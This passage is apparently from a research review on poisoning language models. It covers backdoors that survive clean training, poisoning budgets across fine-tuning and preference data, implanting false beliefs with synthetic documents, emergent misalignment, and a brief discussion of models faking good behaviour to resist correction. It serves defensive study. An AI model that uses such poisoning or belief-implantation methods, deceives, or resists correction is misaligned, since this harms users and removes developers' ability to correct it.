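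*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) most closely tests the part about triggers. The researchers studied eight backdoors in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including two models whose developers had planted backdoors during the original pretraining. Twenty steps of training on clean web text, or about 84 million tokens, left the backdoors intact. The researchers then repeated this training with one backdoor's trigger added to 1% of the texts, each time followed by the normal continuation. This removed that backdoor and often others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, for instance, training the model to ignore a trigger for switching to German also suppressed a backdoor for switching to French.

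Removing one backdoor sometimes removed others, which shows that what a model learns about different triggers is not completely separate. Bouger and colleagues propose that a developer could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of also removing an attacker's unknown one. But all their triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore such odd phrases. Backdoors that made a model write one fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others.

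Other results do not fit a simple division between hidden triggers and general preferences. In Zhan and colleagues' experiment, training on clean data removed most of the backdoor, even though the data presumably never contained the trigger. The clean examples were software tasks much like those in which the trigger appeared, so training on the normal action could also affect the model's response to the trigger. Random web text probably has less influence on how a model responds to a trigger made of three strange words. In terms of Ren's analysis, the similarity between the clean and triggered inputs may matter more than whether the clean data contains the trigger.

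In the agent experiment, the backdoor triggered by ordinary text survived clean training far better than the one triggered by a rare string. This also counts against the idea that backdoors survive because clean data doesn't include their triggers, since the rare string should then have lasted at least as well. The tests placed the ordinary trigger in requests to set up software, where running an installation command is natural, and the rare one in unrelated tasks. A planted action may last better when it fits what the model would do anyway.

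The agent and comment experiments also differ in ways unrelated to triggers. The strongest agent backdoors came from a stated rule, whereas the slanted comments were example answers, whose effects lasted poorly in the agents too. Their model sizes also barely overlap. Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of size on planted preferences in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so the decline Graf and colleagues measured may not continue. A better test would plant the same preference in the same models, with and without a trigger, and give them all the same clean training.

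### Poison at more than one stage

Developers also buy or collect post-training data from outsiders, so this data can be poisoned too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave the attack a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced that rate almost to zero, whether the models trained on the preferences directly or through reinforcement learning. The preference data concerned harmlessness, so the models practiced on situations close to the one the attacker had targeted.

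The result changed when the preference data was poisoned. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals in fine-tuning alone had no effect by the end of training. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs alone gave the attack a 92.8% success rate, and poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues treat the last two attacks as having the same budget, but the percentages refer to different datasets, so the attacks may not have used the same number of poisoned examples.

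Poisoning both datasets mattered more with reinforcement learning, where a separate reward model, trained on the preference data, scored the answers. Poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect by itself. Poisoning the fine-tuning data as well made the attack work in the larger models, but not in the 1.7-billion-parameter one. A developer who tested each dataset separately could therefore conclude that both were safe.

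Sanderson and colleagues infer that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without erasing it. Most of their evidence is too weak to support this, because they poisoned the stage that would otherwise have cleaned the model. The backdoor may have survived because the model never received the training that removes it. In one experiment, they put a clean stage of preference training between the two poisoned stages, and the later poison could not restore the backdoor. The pirate models are better evidence that a backdoor can remain after it stops appearing in a model's behavior.

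### The cost of resistance

A model whose early values are hard to change is harder for attackers to corrupt, but also harder for its developers to correct. In the one-logit model, a developer who found it refusing something harmless would need as many steps to undo the refusal as an attacker would, because the update rule is the same regardless of who chose the examples or why.

Some forms of resistance avoid this conflict. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can apply a penalty such as elastic weight consolidation to its customers' training and switch it off for its own corrections. A developer who hardens a finished model before releasing its weights can keep an unhardened copy. Neither option helps if the resistance comes from pretraining, since every later version of the model inherits it.

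Developers still have advantages over most attackers, since they can use far more data and return to a checkpoint from before the problem began. But if the problem began in pretraining, there may be no clean checkpoint with the abilities they need. Graf and colleagues warn that a repair may then require training a model from scratch. Developers may also not know that anything needs correcting, as with the poisoned agents that did well on ordinary tests.

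A model might resist correction by behaving well during training to keep its goals. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* treats the 2024 result as some evidence that this is possible. Developers could try to use early training to instil acceptance of correction as a value, so that the model's resistance to later change would protect that value too. The experiments on planted behaviour did not test whether such a value would last.

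## Can a few documents overturn an established fact?

Earlier training should protect a model's factual knowledge better than its refusals, because a well-known fact appears many times in pretraining and agrees with much else the model has learned. But a few exposures to a false text can disturb a model's answers on related subjects. Training a large model to assert a false claim consistently across many kinds of question has taken thousands of documents, and even then, when challenged, models often dropped claims that contradict basic science.

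### How researchers measure belief

The simplest test is a direct question with a true and a false answer. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, score a model's belief as

log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

If a model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Paris" as the capital of France and 0.02 to "Marseille", the score is 3.4. A negative score means that the model assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one.

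A model might give the false answer because it has memorised one sentence, without using the claim anywhere else. So Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also measured how deeply the model held a belief. One of their false claims was that cakes bake at 450°F, when 350°F is normal. They asked indirect questions that never mentioned the claim, such as a request for smart oven code or for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. They also challenged the model by warning it that its training had included something false, asking it to find errors in a text that stated the claim, and having a second model argue against it for four turns.

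Their last test used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations. They trained it to tell true general-knowledge statements from false ones, then applied it to the implanted claim and the fact that claim replaced. They counted the implant as successful if the probe labelled the claim true and the fact false.

### A few exposures can spill into other answers

In *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text contained one of 12 keywords for a colour, place, job or food. Some texts were true and others were bizarre, such as one that associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on that text, a model was more likely to give vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water or human skin.

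They call this effect priming, and measure it by averaging a ratio over prompts on the same theme:

probability of the keyword after training / probability before training

The best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in the new text before training on it. Texts caused priming when this probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and very little otherwise. This was true of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The pattern also appeared among texts that shared a keyword and a set of test prompts, so it was not just that rare words have more room to rise. However, priming is measured as a ratio, which can make a small change look large, since a rise from 0.01% to 1% counts as a hundredfold.

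In the main experiments, one of the eight examples in each batch was the text, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. When Sun and colleagues spaced the exposures 20 batches apart, three were enough for the pattern to appear.

As in the one-logit example, a surprising text takes a larger change to learn. If the same weights also affect other prompts about colours, the larger change could carry over to them. Priming increased with memorisation of the text in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, and the cause remains unknown.

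Two methods reduced priming, which limits the side effects of a false text, but the model still learned the text itself. One method adds sentences that lead up to the surprising keyword in smaller steps, so that it is less unexpected. On the 48 texts that caused the most priming, this cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. The other method discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights, which cut priming in PaLM 2 by a median of 96%.

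A language model can remember text that contradicts common knowledge longer than text that agrees with it. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024) added five false stories to the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter PaLM model, using 200 phrasings of each. The model could still fill in many of the stories' keywords 10,000 steps after it last saw them, and even ten exposures had an effect that lasted as long. It forgot stories that used the same keywords but agreed with common knowledge faster, as it did versions with the words shuffled.

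Most of these runs used batches of two examples, so each exposure made up half of a training step, a far larger share than a document would have in pretraining. The test also measured whether the model could complete a story, which it could do without treating the story as true.

### Repeating a false answer

Churina and colleagues tested whether repetition could replace known answers. They further pretrained Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on texts about 52 well-established facts, varying the share of texts that gave a plausible wrong answer. When 10% of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the texts were false, and to over 55% when at least 90% were, reaching about 64% in the largest model. The share of answers that matched neither version changed little, so false answers mostly replaced correct ones.

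At the two lower doses, false answers were no more common than false texts. The true texts seem to have limited the effect of the false ones, as refusals did in the earlier example of mixed training data. A web corpus should protect established facts in the same way, because they appear in it many times.

The models' preferences stayed nearly constant over long stretches of training and then flipped quickly. When all the texts were false, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps of four short texts each, which is fewer than 80 texts per fact. But the models trained only on these 52 facts, so the false texts were much more concentrated than a few bad documents in an ordinary corpus.

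Well-known, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, the opposite of what we would expect if frequent repetition in pretraining protected them. On average, the false answer overtook the true one only in the network's last layers. Guo and colleagues saw a similar late reversal when fine-tuning weakened refusals, so much of the original knowledge may have remained in both cases.

The effects spread beyond the training texts. The models also gave fewer correct answers in Russian, although they gave unclear answers more often than the false one. Scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply, while training on unpoisoned text caused only a modest decline. Early in training, the models could write coherent justifications for their false answers, but after more than 1,000 steps these broke down into loops and fragments. Part of the drop in commonsense scores may therefore come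 from general damage to the models rather than the spread of false beliefs.

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) found that contradictions can also damage unrelated facts. The researchers taught small GPT models 2,000 facts, then 1,000 more, and then trained them on contradictions of the second group. With full fine-tuning, the contradictions took about twice as many passes to learn as new facts did. Learning 1,000 new facts lowered accuracy on the original 2,000 to about 93% in the smallest model, but learning as few as 10 to 100 contradictions lowered it below 60%.

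The models therefore resisted contradictions only slightly, and when they did learn them, their knowledge of other facts got worse. However, these were old models with at most 6 billion parameters, and they had learned the contradicted facts only recently, in fine-tuning. The results may differ for facts learned in pretraining. More encouragingly for defenders, a simple classifier could use a pretrained model's activations and gradients to sort statements into familiar, new and contradictory with about 95% accuracy. A developer could in principle use it to flag contradictions before training on them.

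### Implanting a claim with thousands of documents

In synthetic document fine-tuning, researchers train a model on documents that another model has written as if a chosen claim were true. They use it to study how a model behaves when it holds a known false belief. Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 assistant, one at a time. For each claim, they used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

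Models usually began to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and further documents increased belief most for the least plausible claims. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to install a backdoor that made models output gibberish, though their training settings were very different.

The researchers sorted the claims by plausibility. The table includes results from a stricter probe, which they trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, including true statements implanted the same way. They ran that test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 20 false claims implanted at once.

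| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the model find the error when asked to criticise a text stating the claim? | Claims the strict probe missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually not | All |
| Recent event before that date | Golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually not | 3 of 5 |
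| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually not | None |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Often | None |

Most claims, except those that contradicted basic knowledge, also affected the model's answers to indirect questions, and the model maintained them in debate. Warning the model that it had trained on something false only slightly reduced its belief. Having a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model think critically about a question for up to 1,200 tokens did not consistently reduce its belief. In one case, its reasoning mentioned the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

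The model used the implanted inverse-cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Anyone who tested the model only on physics problems would have overestimated how deeply it held the belief.

To test whether the models were only pretending to believe the documents, Slocum and colleagues compared them with a model that they had told to pretend a claim was true. That model also did well on direct questions, but it mostly stopped pretending when told to examine its own reasoning. The strict probe's success does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieved the claims. The synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected a trace of that style.

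Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for disbelief in another way. They translated activations from the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up as it answered. In models trained on 10,000 documents about one false claim, these words were no longer prominent for that claim but remained so for other false claims. However, the models became worse at telling real people, places and things from fictional ones, including invented names they had never seen.

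### What makes a claim easier to implant

The probability a model gave to false claims before it was trained on them was a fair predictor of which ones it would adopt. Slocum and colleagues measured this probability using the false options in multiple-choice questions. In most of their tests, it accounted for around 60% of the variation in success among the 24 claims. The model's own ratings of how plausible the claims were predicted success less well.

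Documents that cited well-known institutions worked about as well as documents that cited invented ones or none, so a developer cannot count on a model to discount claims from unknown sources. Agreement among the documents mattered more than the sources they cited. A wider variety of documents also made the model more likely to use the claim when answering indirect questions.

Related evidence comes from models with no earlier knowledge. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the two solutions' combined probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0% when the errors were random, but 48.8% when they all followed one false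 rule. Smaller models gave correct solutions no more probability than wrong ones in either case.

So training may filter out scattered mistakes to some extent, but a consistent falsehood can be as easy to learn as the truth. It is unclear why, because two experiments designed to show that models favour whatever compresses best did not support that explanation. Consistency is also not always enough, since one other false rule did somewhat worse than the truth.

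### Surprising text and implausible claims

Training on a text changes a model's other answers more when the model initially assigns a lower probability to the text, an effect called priming. However, claims that the model initially assigns a lower probability to are harder to implant as deep beliefs. These results can both be true because priming only requires one word to become more likely in the wrong places, while a deep belief requires compatible answers to many questions, including questions that the training documents never discuss.

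An inverse-cube law of gravity conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits, tides and the formulas in physics textbooks. When someone asks the model to check the claim, any of these can lead it back to the correct law. Far fewer facts depend on the right temperature for a cake. This would explain why related knowledge protects some facts much better than others, but neither team tested it directly. Researchers could do so by implanting claims to which the model assigns equally low probability but which conflict with different numbers of other facts.

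If this is right, earlier knowledge protects a model least on the topics attackers are most likely to target. Few attackers would gain much from convincing a model that gravity works differently. A false story about a company, a product or a recent event is more useful to them, and the model may know little that contradicts it.

### Does model size help?

In the available experiments, false claims were no harder to implant in larger models. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Belief in the claims was high at every size on open-ended questions, and stronger in larger models on two harder tests. In the GPT-4.1 family, which they trained on conversations instead of documents, the method worked best on the largest model. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models generalise better from small amounts of fine-tuning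 data, as in the experiments on transfer.

They had developed their method on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which may have favoured models of that kind. Like most of the poisoning studies, the experiment also did not separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of pretraining. GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested, came out in April 2025, and current models are far more capable. Sutradhar and Roger, whose own models had at most 27 billion parameters, think that stronger models' beliefs could be harder to change, because these models have stronger priors and are better able to detect when a claim conflicts with their existing knowledge.

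## Can a few narrow examples change a model's values as a whole?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, though many models show little of this effect. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for Python code with insecure code, without warning the user. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts.

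The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance (Schreiber and Goldstein, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026). *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-4.1 was more susceptible, at about 50%.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls from the original work. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither made the models broadly misaligned. Betley's team suggested that the teaching version was harmless because an assistant could give those answers without bad intentions.

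Later studies found misaligned answers even after training on the teaching control. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when a question had a similar educational framing. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had misalignment rates of 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version and 1.8% to 5.2% after training on the original insecure code.

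### Replications and model size

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but it appeared consistently in only two of the 12 open models they trained on insecure code. Those two had 235 and 671 billion parameters, and the effect generally grew with model size. Training on reckless medical advice had a stronger effect, which misaligned all 12 models and was also greater in larger ones.

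Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size in eight open models. They fine-tuned each on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A rise from 20% to 40% is therefore a shift of 0.25.

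| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The two results on model size are compatible, since the largest model here has 70 billion parameters and insecure code had a consistent effect only above 200 billion. The two newest models, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, changed least, but that may not mean they have stronger values. Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA fine-tuning left parts of 48 of its 64 layers unchanged. Gemma 4 became noticeably more deceptive, even though its other behaviour hardly changed.

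### Characters the model already knows

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones. Emergent misalignment may occur because the model can fit narrow bad data by shifting towards a malicious kind of writer it has already learned to imitate.

Suppose a model initially gives odds of one to a million that the assistant it is imitating is malicious rather than careful. Suppose also that a malicious assistant is twice as likely to supply a piece of insecure code without warning. If the model followed Bayes' rule, each example would double the odds:

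odds after n examples = 2ⁿ / 1,000,000

The odds would pass one to one at the twentieth example. If they had started at one to a billion, they would do so only ten examples later. If the user had asked for insecure code to use in a lesson, a careful assistant would also supply it, so the odds would barely change.

Gradient descent moves the weights in directions that make the training answers more likely, although it does not follow Bayes' rule. Training could do this by strengthening a malicious character in general, or by making the model malicious only when it writes code. Coding examples alone cannot separate these two solutions, so the outcome depends on which is easier to reach from the existing weights. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Anna Soligo and colleagues argued that same year that the broad solution is more stable and gives a lower loss.

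*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports internal evidence for such characters. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on the activations GPT-4o produced when processing pretraining text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad code or advice. The most influential feature, which they named "toxic persona", responded to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm.

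Nadaf tested whether fine-tuning needs such a structure. He had the 14-billion-parameter model read the same answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and recorded how its activations differed. The differences had similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. But blocking Nadaf's directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, and that alone may explain why the misalignment didn't spread. Nadaf also took the directions from a model already trained as an assistant, so they may not all come from pretraining.

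Wang and colleagues describe work by Edward Turner and colleagues, who produced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, and 99% of its answers were coherent. Turner's team also found that a very small change to the weights could produce the effect, using a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest kind, on a single weight matrix.

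Researchers disagree about whether these changes amount to a single bad character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different data. The directions for bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical, but the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.48% to 15.28%.

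Li and colleagues propose that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training data. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data produced less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. They averaged the prompts in small groups and used the layer with the best result, which probably makes the relationship look stronger. Models that they instead told to act evil showed no consistent pattern. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

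Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. So even if there is no single evil character, a model's existing concepts influence how far the effects of narrow fine-tuning spread.

### How much bad data does it take?

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but in the code dataset it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. In both cases, the toxic persona feature became more active at 5%, a level at which their ordinary tests detected no misalignment.

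Those tests may have missed the bad behaviour because clean data can confine it to certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling the code data, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

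This fits the idea of a model choosing between characters. Ordinary conversations are evidence against an assistant that is malicious everywhere, but not against one that is malicious only around code. The clean data therefore helps the model learn when to misbehave. Similarly, in *Homeopathic Learning*, a 2026 paper by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, clean lists of numbers helped a model learn when to answer in German.

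The length of training and the learning rate matter as well as the data mixture. In five of the seven runs where insecure code misaligned an open model, Schreiber and Goldstein could stop training early enough to avoid measurable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the trained coding behaviour. They could not do this with medical advice, where misalignment appeared much earlier. For GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3% of its default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding behaviour.

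### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a preference for cats, generates lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers may develop the same preference. The effect largely depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model.

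A short calculation shows why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀, and a small change δ gives the teacher its trait. Let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

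δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

If a student model starts from the same weights as its teacher, then to a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any data cannot move the student away from the change that training made to the teacher, and usually moves it partly towards that change. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between them is large and mostly unrelated to the trait, so this conclusion no longer follows.

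The same list of numbers can thus teach a preference to one model but not to another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists examples of this effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, but attributes it to LoRA. If that is correct, a shared base model may not be enough to transfer the preference under full fine-tuning.

### Telling the model that the behaviour was requested

The teaching control suggests why inoculation prompts might work. If the training examples include an instruction that requests the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, the model may be less likely to learn that behaviour as part of its own character.

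According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Daniel Tan and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3% this way. But *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models had still learned the behaviour. It returned when the prompt resembled the training instruction, and to some extent when the prompt only mentioned writing code. Dubiński and colleagues found that some harmless instructions also made the behaviour return in GPT-4.1.

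The source of the training answers also mattered. In an experiment with false answers to trivia questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training instruction about 22% of the time when it had learned from another model's answers, and 12% when it had learned from its own. When it had learned from its own, it no longer gave any misaligned answers under other instructions. Using the model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1 but not with Qwen3-32B.

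### Restoring good behaviour

A small amount of good data can reverse most of the visible effect. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, then trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on good health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Training on a different subject seems to have suppressed the broader misalignment more than the tendency to write insecure code.

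Such recovery is easy to overestimate. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that 40 examples of good financial advice sharply reduced misalignment in a Qwen2.5 model, which then appeared to resist a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 good conversations, and it then appeared safe on ordinary questions. Under a code-like prompt, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as on ordinary questions.

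### Would stronger values help?

Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without teaching it to refuse harmful requests. It had some narrow problems but no general misalignment, and fine-tuning on bad advice changed it about as much as it changed the ordinary model. Its lack of general misalignment is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning strips away a shallow layer of good behaviour, and that training deeper values would therefore help. If good behaviour were only a shallow layer, a model without safety training should behave badly from the start. Safety training did provide some protection when reinforcement learning rewarded smaller reasoning models for bad answers.

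Rao and colleagues also saw little change in how their misaligned models handled plainly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from a model ceasing to refuse such requests, and a developer who tests only refusals could miss it.

If the cause is instead a rich set of concepts that lets a model draw broad conclusions from few examples, stronger values should help less. They would make a malicious character less likely at the start, but in the calculation above, the attacker needed only ten more examples to overcome a thousandfold reduction. On this account, a model with a strong, general character could also learn a narrow bad habit without changing elsewhere. In an apparently discouraging result, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more after training on insecure code. They suggest these models may just be more sensitive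 to fine-tuning in general. A model that starts with a higher score can also drop further.

Part of the effect may come from how researchers measure it. If so, apparent differences in the strength of models' values should shrink when tests control for answer length, coherence and the choice of questions. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, reports that after training on unusual but harmless tastes, 4.5% to 5.9% of models' coherent answers counted as misaligned. A low rate of misaligned answers after bad training is therefore weak evidence of a malicious character. But Domingues and colleagues found almost no shift in models trained on good answers to the same prompts, so measurement cannot explain the large shifts in some of their other models.

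The most direct test of stronger values is OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave a model additional training that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. They then fine-tuned this model and an earlier version of it on bad medical advice and measured how far each model's scores fell.

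| Test | Fall in the earlier version | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's model specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The extra training did little to stop the model from learning to give bad medical advice, but it greatly reduced how far the bad behavior spread to other subjects. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found a similar pattern when they gave a 20-billion-parameter model a written set of principles and then rewarded it for breaking them. Halfway through one kind of training, the model with the principles gave harmful answers 60% of the time in the situation where the researchers rewarded them, compared with 82% for the original model. By the end, the two were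 about equal. But in a separate test, the tendency to lie rose less in the model with the principles than in the original.

Neither experiment shows that the values themselves provided the protection. Khursheed and colleagues saw about the same delay when they left out the principle against causing harm. The earlier version in OpenAI's comparison had received no reinforcement learning, so any long period of reinforcement learning might have made the model harder to change. OpenAI had also trained a model with an equal amount of ordinary reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning that model on the same medical advice would help show whether the protection came from the values or from reinforcement learning in general.

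## Does changing the pretraining data make a model harder to corrupt?

OpenAI taught its model beneficial traits late in training, through reinforcement learning. A developer could instead put good values into the pretraining data, or leave dangerous knowledge out of it. So far, leaving knowledge out has protected models better. Models pretrained on data with good values tend to behave better from the start, but in the few tests with harmful fine-tuning they were about as easy to corrupt as other models. Models that had never learned a dangerous subject resisted thousands of steps of hostile training.

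### Rewriting harmful web pages

Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tried an early form of this in 2023, with models of about 100 million parameters. They included scores in the pretraining data for how well each text matched human preferences. The resulting models wrote less toxic text than models that learned the preferences in fine-tuning.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) worked with 1.7-billion-parameter models. They used a classifier to score 600 billion tokens of web text for harm, from 0 to 5. A language model rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the risks or the history. For example, a page about postcards of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened. The most harmful pages became dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and essays on why the request was wrong.

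They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, so that the model learned to predict the tag when text turned harmful. As the model writes, a decoding method called SafeBeam compares several possible continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

Maini and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training, which included refusals, and finally fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows attack success rates at each stage.

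| Model | After pretraining | After safety training | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining with SafeBeam | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

### A lower start or a slower change?

After the mathematics training, each model's rate of harmful answers rose most of the way back to its level before safety training. It reached 88% of that level for the ordinary model, 80% for the safety-pretrained model, and 72% for the same model with SafeBeam. The paper describes the safety-pretrained models as highly robust, with "only a marginal increase" in harmful answers, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 0.7% to 23.0%.

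These percentages are rough, because the base models had to continue harmful text while the later tests used direct requests. The last two columns are easier to compare because they come from the same tests. The mathematics training multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by about 39 in the ordinary model and about 42 in the safety-pretrained model without SafeBeam. By this measure, the two models were about equally easy to change, and the safety-pretrained one ended with lower odds of a harmful answer because its odds were lower before the mathematics training.

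Starting from a lower rate of harmful answers is still useful, since a company that fine-tunes a model on mathematics would rather have one that answers 23.0% of dangerous requests than one that answers 38.8%. The safety-pretrained models also did better at every stage, and they were no more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked dangerous. But most of the remaining improvement, from 23.0% to 8.3%, depends on SafeBeam, and anyone with the weights can generate text without it.

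Maini and colleagues also built up the pretraining data one ingredient at a time, measuring attack success after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above plus moral education | 20.0% |

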